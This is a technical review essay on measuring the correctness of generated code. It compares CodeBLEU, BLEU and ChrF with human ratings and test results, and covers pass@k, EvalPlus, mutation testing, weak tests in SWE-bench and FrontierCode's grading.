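Within any one model, the score is unrelated to whether a program is correct. Half of model B's 50 programs with a score of 0.70 are correct, and so are half of its 50 programs with a score of 0.40. But the three models' average scores increase linearly with their number of correct programs, so the correlation across models is exactly 1. Across all 300 programs, the correlation is only 0.09. This small correlation arises because programs with high scores are slightly more likely to come from model C, which produces correct programs more often.

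Each program's score is 0.15 above or below its model's average. Averaging cancels that variation and leaves only the differences between the models, which are much smaller. With real programs, score and correctness are probably also weakly related within each model, as the results on HumanEval suggest. An average over several thousand programs can reveal a signal too weak to be useful for judging one of them.

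*PROBE* does not give a correlation for single programs, but *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* does for CodeBERTScore. It tested ten models on HumanEval and MBPP. Calculated from its tables, the correlation between the models' average CodeBERTScore and the share of programs that passed is 0.52 on HumanEval and 0.83 on MBPP. For individual programs, the study found a correlation of only 0.16. Counting the character edits needed to turn a program into the reference did slightly better, at 0.19.

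The CodeBLEU averages in the same tables correlate even more strongly with the pass rates, at 0.97 on HumanEval and 0.92 on MBPP. Part of that is due to two very weak models, CodeLLaMA-13B and WizardCoder-13B. They passed less than 3% of the tasks in either collection and had CodeBLEU averages of about 0.1 or less, so almost any metric would put them last. Without them, the correlation drops to 0.88 on HumanEval and 0.66 on MBPP.

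Among the remaining models, CodeBLEU makes some serious mistakes on MBPP:

| Model | Programs that passed | CodeBLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 80.2% | 0.267 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.6% | 0.249 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 61.9% | 0.306 |
| StarChat2-15B | 53.3% | 0.250 |

CodeQwen scores well above GPT-4, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scores about the same as a model that solves far fewer tasks, possibly because a model's coding style affects its average. A model that happens to write in the style of MBPP's reference solutions would score higher on every task, whether or not its programs work.

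Developers often need to compare two versions of the same model, which usually differ less than a strong model and a weak one. Nogueira and colleagues made a similar comparison by telling each model why its program had failed and letting it revise the program up to twice. The share of programs that passed all their tests rose by five percentage points on average, but CodeBLEU scores hardly changed. The models mostly made small repairs, such as adding a missing import, and the gain came mainly from programs that had not compiled before.

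The flat CodeBLEU scores are not very surprising, because the differences between the six models suggest that a five-point increase in the test pass rate would come with a CodeBLEU increase of only about 0.02 for Python and 0.01 or less for the other three languages. A different version of the CodeBLEU package, or different variable names in the generated code, could change the score by the same amount.

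## Comparing scores with programmers' ratings, and why the metric is still used

The original evidence for CodeBLEU came from programmers' ratings, not test results. Ren and colleagues chose three tasks: writing a Java method from a description, translating Java into C#, and repairing faulty Java methods. They collected outputs from four systems for each of the first two tasks and from three for the last. Ten people who knew both languages rated the outputs for a random sample of 50 inputs, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

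### Correlations over three or four systems

Ren and colleagues correlated the systems' average ratings with their scores on three measures.

| Measure | Writing | Translation | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Exact match | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |

These correlations are high, but each is calculated from only three or four points. With three points, two unrelated measures would have a correlation beyond ±0.979 about 13% of the time, assuming both are normally distributed. With four points, they would exceed ±0.970 about 3% of the time. The results for writing and translation are therefore decent evidence that CodeBLEU and the ratings are related, but they can't show that a metric with a correlation of 0.977 is better than one with 0.967.

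BLEU, exact match and CodeBLEU all ranked the systems in the same order as the judges did on all three tasks. CodeBLEU's only advantage over BLEU is that its scores lie closer to a straight line when plotted against the judges' ratings. The recommended weights are based on even smaller differences. Giving the AST and data-flow matches 80% of the weight raised the three correlations by at most 0.005, to 0.981, 0.975 and 0.980. Ren and colleagues measured this gain on the same eleven systems they used to choose the weights. The AST match alone correlated better with the ratings than the full CodeBLEU did on writing (0.985) and translation (0.977).

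"CodeBLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Code Synthesis" also tests whether the differences in CodeBLEU between systems could be due to the choice of test inputs. The 500 inputs were divided into 20 blocks, and each block was scored separately. Every system differed significantly from the next one down. This shows that CodeBLEU separates these systems consistently, but not that it ranks them correctly, because a metric that consistently gave the worse system a higher score would pass the same check.

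### Faulty code as a repair

Ren and colleagues' full results look much less favourable to CodeBLEU when the three tasks are side by side.

| Task and system | BLEU | Exact match | CodeBLEU | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing, 1 | 12.02 | 3.05% | 18.04 | 1.888 |
| Writing, 2 | 16.82 | 10.50% | 21.71 | 1.990 |
| Writing, 3 | 21.18 | 17.35% | 24.95 | 2.558 |
| Writing, 4 | 26.45 | 20.10% | 30.96 | 3.125 |
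| Translation, 1 | 44.53 | 13.20% | 45.71 | 3.250 |
| Translation, 2 | 54.84 | 31.75% | 61.14 | 3.771 |
| Translation, 3 | 80.18 | 60.20% | 82.74 | 4.036 |
| Translation, 4 (human experts) | 81.14 | 63.50% | 84.75 | 4.252 |
| Repair, 1 | 90.35 | 3.00% | 80.81 | 1.378 |
| Repair, 2 | 91.40 | 7.01% | 82.16 | 1.545 |
| Repair, 3 | 92.80 | 17.60% | 83.85 | 2.022 |

The weakest repair system has a CodeBLEU of 80.81 but a rating close to the minimum, while the best code-writing system has a CodeBLEU of 30.96 and a rating of 3.125. Across all eleven systems, the correlation between CodeBLEU and the ratings is only 0.16.

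The repair scores are high because a faulty method and its corrected version are nearly identical. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2021) measured this in *CodeXGLUE*, using the same collection of bug fixes from public GitHub projects. Besides three trained models, they tested a "naive" method that returns the faulty code unchanged.

| Method | BLEU, up to 50 tokens | Exact fixes | BLEU, 51 to 100 tokens | Exact fixes |
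| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the faulty code | 78.06 | 0.0% | 90.91 | 0.0% |
| LSTM | 76.76 | 10.0% | 72.08 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | 77.21 | 14.7% | 89.25 | 3.7% |
| Model built on CodeBERT | 77.42 | 16.4% | 91.07 | 5.2% |

On the shorter methods, copying the buggy code unchanged gets a higher BLEU score than any of the trained models. On the longer ones, only the CodeBERT model scores higher than copying, by 0.16 points. Lu and colleagues give no CodeBLEU score for copying, although they use CodeBLEU to rank repair systems overall.

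The copying row also gives some evidence about real faults, as opposed to planted ones. People made all the errors in this collection, and because it excludes pairs with syntax errors, most of the faulty methods should contain either logic errors or mistakes that cause crashes. A BLEU of 90.91 is about what a 75-token method would score after three separate one-token changes. Real faults in this collection lower BLEU somewhat more than a single swapped operator does, but the score is still very high for code with a known bug.

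The judges evidently noticed when a bug remained. If they gave every exact fix a 5, the three repair systems' other outputs must have averaged between 1.3 and 1.4. Those same outputs scored about 80 out of 100 on CodeBLEU, with almost no difference between the systems. These estimates are rough, since CodeBLEU for a batch isn't a simple average and the ratings cover fewer programs than the scores do. But they suggest that the systems' CodeBLEU scores differ almost entirely because of how many exact fixes each one made, which exact match counts directly. That would explain why exact match has a correlation of 0.999 here. Ren and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a small bug usually has one fix and the judges compared the outputs with it. They expected CodeBLEU to be the better measure for more general tasks.

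### Ratings of individual translations

Tran and colleagues had already compared BLEU with a programmer's judgment in 2019, one translated method at a time. They also studied Java-to-C# translation, and their nine projects included the four that Ren and colleagues later used. A developer with more than eight years of experience in both languages rated 375 methods from each translation system on a scale from 0 to 4. A 4 meant the translation did the same thing as the reference, a 3 meant it needed minor changes that the developer would be willing to make, and a 0 meant it was useless.

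The Spearman correlation between BLEU and these ratings was 0.523, 0.570 and 0.658 for three systems, or 0.583 on average. Ren and colleagues reported 0.940 for BLEU on translation. The studies used different systems and correlation coefficients, but much of the gap probably comes from averaging. Translations with a perfect rating had BLEU scores from 0.5 to 1. One correct translation scored only 0.4 because it used a different kind of loop and different spacing around a bracket.

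Tran and colleagues call 0.583 a weak correlation, which is debatable, but a second experiment supports their doubts about BLEU. They rearranged pieces of one system's translations without changing its average BLEU. The average rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.62, or about one step on the five-step scale. The rearranged code in their example begins `public bool } String name )`, which no compiler would accept, so this experiment is better evidence about scrambled code than about logic errors.

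RUBY, the graph-based metric Tran and colleagues proposed instead, reached an average correlation of 0.775. These results all depend on a single rater, who went through 2,250 translations in about 45 hours. The rater spent about 72 seconds on each method, including the time to read the Java original and the C# reference, and could easily have overlooked a wrong operator at that speed.

### How large a difference has to be

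Papers often present a new model as better because its score is a point or two higher. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev et al., 2022) tested whether programmers agree with such claims. It compared six metrics on two Python datasets. CoNaLa consists of questions from Stack Overflow, mostly with one-line answers. Hearthstone consists of classes that describe cards in a computer game, and the classes all have nearly the same structure. Programmers graded each answer from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem).

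The table shows the five models for CoNaLa, with grades converted to a scale from 0 to 100. ChrF compares runs of characters instead of tokens.

| Model | BLEU | CodeBLEU | ChrF | Programmers' grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoNaLa baseline | 12.4 | 31.0 | 17.5 | 8.7 |
| TranX | 28.6 | 33.0 | 28.3 | 26.7 |
| TranX, pretrained | 31.5 | 34.1 | 31.1 | 35.2 |
| TranX, pretrained and reranked | 33.1 | 34.3 | 32.7 | 40.1 |
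| Codex | 33.0 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.9 |

CodeBLEU gives the baseline 31.0 and the best TranX model 34.3, although the programmers graded the TranX model almost five times as high. BLEU fails to separate a different pair, giving Codex and the best TranX model about the same score. The correlation with the programmers' grades, calculated from this table, is 0.85 for BLEU, 0.89 for CodeBLEU and above 0.99 for ChrF. CodeBLEU was at a disadvantage here because a single line of code contains little structure and data flow to compare.

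Five models are too few to show how large a difference in score has to be to reflect a difference in programmers' grades, so Evtikhiev and colleagues created synthetic models. They took a real model's answers and replaced between 1% and 30% of them, either swapping the worst-graded answers for the best available from any model or swapping the best-graded for the worst. This gave them about 80 models for CoNaLa and 30 for Hearthstone. For every pair of models, they tested whether the metric's scores differed significantly and whether the programmers' grades did too.

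On CoNaLa, when two models' scores differed by two to five points, every metric disagreed with the programmers' ratings in at least 9% of pairs. Evtikhiev and colleagues concluded that the difference must be at least five points for a claim that one model is better to be right 95% of the time. CodeBLEU fell slightly short of that standard even at five to ten points, where it disagreed in 5.8% of pairs, but it never disagreed above ten points. On Hearthstone the threshold was two points, but BLEU disagreed in 27% of pairs even when the difference was four points or more.

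| Metric | Disagreement with programmers, CoNaLa | Disagreement, Hearthstone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 18.0% | 45.1% |
| CodeBLEU | 16.5% | 62.5% |
| RUBY | 19.2% | 33.6% |
| ChrF | 8.5% | 28.3% |

CodeBLEU did very poorly on Hearthstone mostly because it is insensitive. Its scores did not differ significantly in 356 of 435 pairs, though the programmers' grades differed in three quarters of those. In the 46 pairs where its scores differed significantly and by at least one point, they always agreed with the programmers' grades. The synthetic models may exaggerate this insensitivity, because Evtikhiev and colleagues chose which answers to swap based on the answers' grades, which guarantees a change in the average grade but may barely change the metric's score.

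"Out of the BLEU" recommends ChrF as the standard metric for code generation. ChrF tracks programmers' grades better than BLEU does, but it compares runs of characters and, like BLEU, doesn't check a program's logic. Changing `<` to `<=` adds one character and leaves almost every run of characters in the program intact, so the score barely changes even if the program now gives wrong results.

Their paper also explains why an average score can be hard to interpret. Asked to join the strings in a list, the baseline answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which is useless but has a BLEU score of 48. If all of one model's answers are like this, while half of another model's answers are perfect and the other half score 0, both models average about 50, but only the second solves any problems.

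### What a rating says about correctness

On both rating scales, a 3 out of 4 means that the code is useful but needs a small change, and a program with one wrong operator fits that description. A CodeBLEU of 0.95 for such a program agrees reasonably well with that rating, so ratings of helpfulness can't show whether a metric detects logic errors. To test that, raters would have to judge correctness separately, or someone would have to run the code. Dristi and Dwyer make the same criticism of Evtikhiev and colleagues' study. They say that it didn't execute the programs and so can't settle whether the metrics are inadequate.

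The ratings do measure whether a programmer could make use of the code, which tests miss. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, studied this with 49 professional programmers. For each of 12 HumanEval problems, each programmer saw the tests, the reference solution and a program by one of five models. They judged whether the two programs were equivalent, how useful the model's program would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to correct.

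The programmers considered 75 of the 77 generated programs that passed their tests at least somewhat useful, but also 90 of the 213 that failed (42%). In one example, a function for counting even and odd numbers fails its tests because of a logic error that can be fixed by adding a call that takes the absolute value. Its edit similarity to the reference, which is based on the number of characters that have to change, is 0.93, and the programmers also rated it highly.

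The 42% is probably higher than it would be for a random sample. Dibia and colleagues wanted to study cases where tests and similarity disagree, so they included more problems where the strongest model's program failed but closely resembled the reference.

Usefulness had a correlation of 0.94 with the estimated effort of fixing the program and 0.87 with its perceived accuracy. Among the automatic measures, passing the tests predicted usefulness best, with a correlation of 0.62, followed by edit similarity at 0.48 and BLEU at 0.36. Dibia and colleagues did not test CodeBLEU. They then created a combined measure that gave every program that passed a score of 1 and every other program its edit similarity, which raised the correlation to 0.70. Similarity added information only about the programs that failed. Those that looked unlike the reference were rarely useful, while those that resembled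 it ranged from useless to very useful.

This is good evidence that similarity can measure how close a failed program came to being correct. However, the programmers in the study had the reference solution next to the generated program, so they could find errors by comparing the two. Someone who asks a model for code has no reference, and may spend far longer finding a wrong operator than replacing it. The effort ratings don't include that search. A nearly correct program is also less useful if nobody reads it before it runs.

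### The case for similarity metrics

Evtikhiev and colleagues defend the continued use of similarity metrics despite their own findings. One reason is the familiar one that tests take work to write. Another is that small models may pass so few tests that the results can't distinguish them. And of two programs that both fail, one may be much closer to a solution. Their example is the task of removing the `None` values from a dictionary `d`:

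```
print(dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)))
list(d.values())
```

The first answer is clearly closer. It has one extra bracket, which any programmer would fix within seconds. But the condition `if v` also removes zeros and empty strings, and deleting the bracket would not fix that. Partial credit seems reasonable, but a high score would not reveal the second mistake.

Dibia and colleagues add that running generated code can be a security risk. They recommend using tests when good ones are available and consider edit similarity a reasonable substitute otherwise. They also doubt that correct programs often look very different from the reference, because programmers prefer conventional solutions and models learn from their code. This may hold for short, routine functions, but it fits less well with Lachaux and colleagues' finding that most working translations were not identical to the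 reference, though those translations may still have been similar to it.

Convenience also helps explain how common CodeBLEU is. Dristi and Dwyer say such metrics appeal to researchers because they are fast and need no tests. They counted 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU by searching Google Scholar and arXiv and removing papers that only mentioned it. The same search found fewer papers that used CrystalBLEU, CodeBERTScore or CodeScore. The count doesn't separate papers that relied on CodeBLEU for their main conclusion from those that reported it as an extra.

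Benchmarks probably also helped keep CodeBLEU in use. CodeXGLUE, which appeared a year after CodeBLEU and shares several of its authors, uses it as the overall score for writing, translating and repairing code. Anyone comparing a new model with earlier results on those tasks has to report CodeBLEU.

### CodeBLEU beside test results in 2026

Some researchers report CodeBLEU even when they also have tests. In *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained small models called CallerGen to write a function after seeing the code that calls it. Their main measure is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts passes all tests. They describe CodeBLEU as a complementary measure of how closely the code matches the reference in wording and structure, and they weight its components equally so that their scores can be compared with those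 in other papers.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also state, in *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations*, that CodeBLEU does not guarantee functional equivalence. Their system, Multisage, gives a language model extra information about a program before the model translates it from C++ to Java. They evaluate it mainly by the share of translations that pass all tests.

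Both papers contain pairs of systems that the two measures rank in opposite order.

| Benchmark | System | Passed all tests | CodeBLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval-X, translation | Multisage (15B) | 71.3% | 42.9 |
| | InterTrans | 67.3% | 69.5 |
| CallerEval | GPT-5.2-Codex | 32.6% | 41.1 |
| | CallerGen (0.5B) | 22.8% | 41.3 |
| CoderEval | CallerGen (0.5B) | 23.7% | 27.3 |
| | CodeGen (350M) | 8.8% | 29.8 |

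Liu and colleagues say that CodeBLEU's trends are broadly consistent with the test results, which is fair for their models as a group. Across the 16 systems they tested with the calling code and a description, the correlation between CodeBLEU and the share of first attempts that passed is 0.70 on CoderEval and 0.84 on CallerEval. As with Nogueira and colleagues' six models, such a correlation still allows large errors when comparing two particular models. A model with half a billion parameters scores slightly higher on CodeBLEU than GPT-5.2-Codex, which solved far more of the tasks.

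Wang and colleagues interpret CodeBLEU less consistently. When Multisage raised one model's CodeBLEU from 30.9 to 42.9, they took this as a sign that the code's structural quality had also improved, but when InterTrans, a rival system that translates through intermediate languages, scored 69.5, they attributed the score to surface similarity. Choosing between two versions of their own method by CodeBLEU alone would also favor the one that produces more wrong programs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model, using Multisage from the start gave a success rate of 95.7% and a CodeBLEU of 52.4, while using it only to repair failed translations gave a lower success rate, 92.1%, and a higher CodeBLEU, 55.4.

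## Running the generated code

A program with one wrong operator may look almost the same as the reference but give a different output for some inputs. Tests can reveal that difference. The evaluator first puts the program in an isolated environment, because nobody has read it and it could delete files or contact other computers. The evaluator then runs it on chosen inputs and counts how many outputs match the expected ones.

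Most benchmarks count a program as correct only if it passes every test. Some instead report the share of tests passed, which gives partial credit. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) calls this the test pass rate. But on random lists of ten numbers from 0 to 999, the version of `count_below` with `<=` would pass about 99 of 100 tests.

### From passed tests to pass@k

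Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@k, the chance that any of k attempts succeeds, allows for this. Chen and colleagues calculate it from a larger batch of n programs, of which c pass:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is therefore the chance that k programs drawn from the batch are all failures. If a model writes ten programs and three pass:

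```
pass@1 = 1 − C(7, 1)/C(10, 1) = 1 − 7/10   = 0.30
pass@5 = 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 = 0.92
```

Treating 3/10 as the model's exact success rate gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. The number of passing programs varies from batch to batch, and an unlucky batch lowers the estimate more than an equally lucky one raises it, so the estimate is too low on average. The formula with C(n, k) is unbiased, but its results still vary widely when the batch is small. With two passing programs instead of three, pass@5 would be 0.78. To reduce this variation, Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem.

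A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can tell which of the k programs works. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. When Chen and colleagues picked one of the 100 programs by the probability the model assigned to its text, without using test results, the chosen program solved the problem 44.5% of the time.

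Nogueira and colleagues object that pass@k does not show how close a failed program was to being correct. A program with one wrong operator scores the same as an empty file if the tests catch the error.

### Inputs on which the error matters

Suppose the only test of `count_below` uses the list [1, 2, 9] and the limit 5. The right answer is 2, and the version with `<=` also returns 2, so it passes. With the list [1, 5, 9] and the same limit, the right answer is 1, but the faulty version returns 2 and fails. A test detects a logic error only if it includes an input for which the error changes the result. The correct versions that CodeBLEU penalized, including the one rewritten with `sum`, pass both tests.

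Early benchmarks had few test inputs. According to Paul and colleagues, MBPP has three tests per task, and DS-1000, a collection of data science problems, averages 1.6. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues made the first large measurement of how many wrong programs pass such tests. They built a tool called EvalPlus to add tests to HumanEval, which had fewer than ten per problem.

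EvalPlus gives ChatGPT the reference solution and asks for difficult inputs, about 30 per problem. EvalPlus then alters these to create up to 1,000 more, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It runs the reference solution on each input to get the expected output. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per problem on average. For four of the 26 models, the table shows the share of problems each solved in a single attempt.

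| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

About one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that had passed was wrong. Phind-CodeLlama also moved from last of these four models to second. The reduction of up to 28.9% given in the paper's summary is the relative drop in pass@100 for the worst-affected model, not a drop of 28.9 percentage points.

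One of ChatGPT's programs was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order in Python. The elements happened to come out sorted for the original inputs, but not for the new input, in which both lists were [6, 8, 1].

Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, ten of which were logic errors. A function for checking dates contains the condition `month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`. Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the function rejects the 31st of every month. Brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` would fix it. None of the original tests included a date that revealed the error. CodeBLEU would have given an exact copy of this reference a score of 1 and a corrected version a lower score.

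Some of the HumanEval programs that Zhou and colleagues counted as correct when they tested CodeBLEU were therefore probably wrong.

### Making tests stronger

Mistakes in comparisons show up at the boundary, so the easiest improvement is to test values exactly at a limit and one step to either side. EvalPlus does this without being given the limit, by making small changes to existing inputs. For example, adding 1 to the middle number of [1, 4, 9] gives [1, 5, 9], the input that exposes the `<=` error.

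Differential fuzzing, which Dristi and Dwyer used, is another option if there is a runnable reference. The range of the inputs affects how likely it is to find an error. With numbers from 0 to 999, a hundred random lists of ten would all miss the `<=` error about 37% of the time. With numbers from 0 to 9, a single list of ten reveals it about 65% of the time, because the list is much more likely to contain the limit.

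Property-based testing needs neither a reference nor expected outputs. The tester writes down a rule that every correct program must obey, and a tool such as Hypothesis, a Python library, searches for inputs that break it. One rule for `count_below` is that counting two lists separately and adding the results must give the same number as counting the joined list:

```
count_below(xs + ys, limit) == count_below(xs, limit) + count_below(ys, limit)
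```

A program that counts repeated values only once breaks this rule when both lists contain the same small number. The version with `<=` never breaks it, so detecting that version requires another rule, such as that `count_below([limit], limit)` is always 0. The tool searches for inputs, but someone still has to think of the boundary.

Mutation testing produces a mutation score, the share of mutants that fail at least one test. The seven faulty versions of `count_below` in the earlier table of errors can serve as mutants. Both tests use a limit of 5.

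| Mutant | [1, 2, 9], right answer 2 | [1, 5, 9], right answer 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `x <= limit` | 2, missed | 2, detected |
| `limit < x` | 1, detected | 1, missed |
| `return n` inside the loop | 1, detected | 1, missed |
| `n = 1` at the start | 3, detected | 2, detected |
| `n = 2` at the start | 4, detected | 3, detected |
| `return x` | 9, detected | 9, detected |
| Missing `if x < limit :` | 3, detected | 3, detected |

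The first test has a mutation score of 6/7 and the second 5/7. The test that exposes `<=` would, on its own, miss the much worse mistake of counting the elements above the limit. Together the two tests detect all seven mutants.

Even a perfect mutation score doesn't guarantee that tests will detect every wrong program. The version that counts repeated values only once passes both tests, since neither list contains a repeated number. Some mutants, such as the earlier `i != size`, behave exactly like the original, and the tester should leave these out of the calculation.

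Liu and colleagues' results suggest how much this matters for model-written code. They looked for small sets of tests that matched all of HumanEval+ by some standard. A set of about 11 tests per problem detected every mutant that the full set detected. GPT-4 scored 82.9% on it, compared with 76.2% on the full set, so about 11 of its wrong programs passed. When they instead chose tests that detected all the wrong programs written by other models, GPT-4 scored 78.7%, and only about four wrong programs passed. Models seem to share mistakes that small mutations don't imitate well.

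### Weak tests in SWE-bench

Newer benchmarks ask models to change existing software instead of writing one function. SWE-bench takes its tasks from issues that users reported and developers fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change, called a patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that grading uses two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a successful fix. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, to show that the patch hasn't broken anything else. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks that software developers reviewed in 2024.

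The project developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, and a different patch can go wrong in ways they had no reason to test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a task about missing values in a curve-fitting function. The test only covers the case where both x and y have missing values, and a patch that doesn't solve the issue still passes.

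Estimates of how many accepted patches are wrong have risen as researchers have checked more carefully. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches from one agent, which found that 12.75% passed but were wrong, and a study of three systems, which found 7.8%. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and corrected the script that reads test results, and identified 169 wrong patches that had counted as passes on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark. Correcting these results changed 24.4% of the positions in the Verified ranking and 40.9% in the Lite ranking. Running all of a project's existing tests would help, but *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that even patches that pass all of them can be incorrect.

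The highest estimate comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-5 write new tests for SWE-bench Verified, starting with code near the fix that the existing tests never ran. GPT-5 then wrote mutants, here plausible but faulty patches that still passed, and more tests to detect them. The 30 highest-ranked agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

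The new tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 198 of the 500 tasks without the mutants and in 251 with them. Testing code that the original tests had never reached raised that count by only eight. A wrong patch often runs the same lines as a correct one but computes something different, so tests that run every line can still miss it.

Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that handle the main case but miss others. Most of the incomplete fixes would also be logic errors in the broader sense used here. In one task, the program had to give another program a database password as text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches passed without converting other types, such as numbers.

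Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark built in a similar way, the new tests lowered the agents' scores by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Adding tests can also make correct code fail. When Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests, they found that the tests for 53 of 500 tasks required details of the developer's own solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the results.

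The original tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the description.

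In one of these tasks, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue report doesn't mention that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. BLEU also penalizes harmless naming differences, but only by a few points. In another task, the developer fixed three separate issues at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

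The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI selected tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 tasks OpenAI did not select may include more flawed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

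OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presented an audit of 100 of the benchmark's tasks. Many of the tests barely checked the required behavior, and one set required a logic error. The software's `IsNotOneOf` operator should return true when a value is not in a list, but a developer had mistakenly made it behave like `IsOneOf`. The benchmark took its tests from that version of the project. They require `IsNotOneOf` to return false for the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, so a correct program fails.

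OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public tasks, while a panel of engineers found 249. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the automated review in 4.1%. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that weak tests are considerably more common than that. OpenAI's reviewers examined only 286 tasks that a filter had flagged, and judged them by inspection, whereas Yu and colleagues searched for wrong patches that would pass.

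These findings don't make similarity metrics a better choice. When a test wrongly accepts or rejects a program, someone can identify the input or requirement responsible and correct it. CodeBLEU gives code with a wrong operator a high score because of its formula, and no change to the reference would fix that.

### Grading whether a maintainer would merge the change

A patch can pass good tests and still be unwelcome, for example because it duplicates existing code or changes unrelated files. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, measures whether a project's maintainers would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which the benchmark's second version largely keeps.

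More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain. A patch scores 0 if it fails any "blocker", a criterion that a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. Any other patch's score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as readable code.

Ordinary tests check behavior where possible. If the model's patch uses different function names from the tests, a language model adapts the tests to the patch, which addresses the `get_annotation` problem. The model being graded must often write its own tests, which have to fail when FrontierCode runs them on the old code. A test that passes on both the old and the new code would not have detected the bug. Language models also grade qualities that tests can't measure, such as whether the patch follows the project's conventions.

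The developers tested their criteria with deliberately wrong patches, to see if any would pass, and with valid patches unlike the reference, to see if any would fail. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere on the same page the 81% refers only to wrongly accepted patches and only to SWE-bench Pro. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also makes the figure hard for outsiders to check.

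Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and emphasizes thoroughness more. For example, a thorough patch fixes the reported bug and any copy of it in similar code. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Each model's share of patches that cleared every blocker must be at least as high as its score, since no patch can score more than 1.

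A model can get a low FrontierCode score without making many logic errors. In one task from the first version, the patch has to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output is correct, but the patch fails a blocker because the lines would go to different places if someone later changed where the function sends warnings. That is a good reason for a maintainer to refuse the patch. A researcher who wants to know how often a model writes faulty logic would need the behavioral test results separately.

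### Costs and limits of execution

Running generated code often takes little time, although Ren and colleagues thought it impractical as a general method. Näumann and colleagues needed only seconds to generate and run each of their random C programs, but 88 hours of GPU time to produce the translations. Running many tests per program takes longer, but Liu and colleagues cut HumanEval+ from 764 tests per problem to 16, and GPT-4's score rose by less than two points, to 78.0%.

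Preparing the environment takes more work, because a program from a real project needs the right versions of the language and of every library it uses. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, for instance because a test needs internet access. It expects this to have very little effect. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so published scores don't all cover the same tasks.

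Isolating the generated code also takes effort. Chen and colleagues ran Codex's programs in gVisor, which imitates the operating system so that programs never interact directly with the real one, and used a firewall to block almost all network connections.

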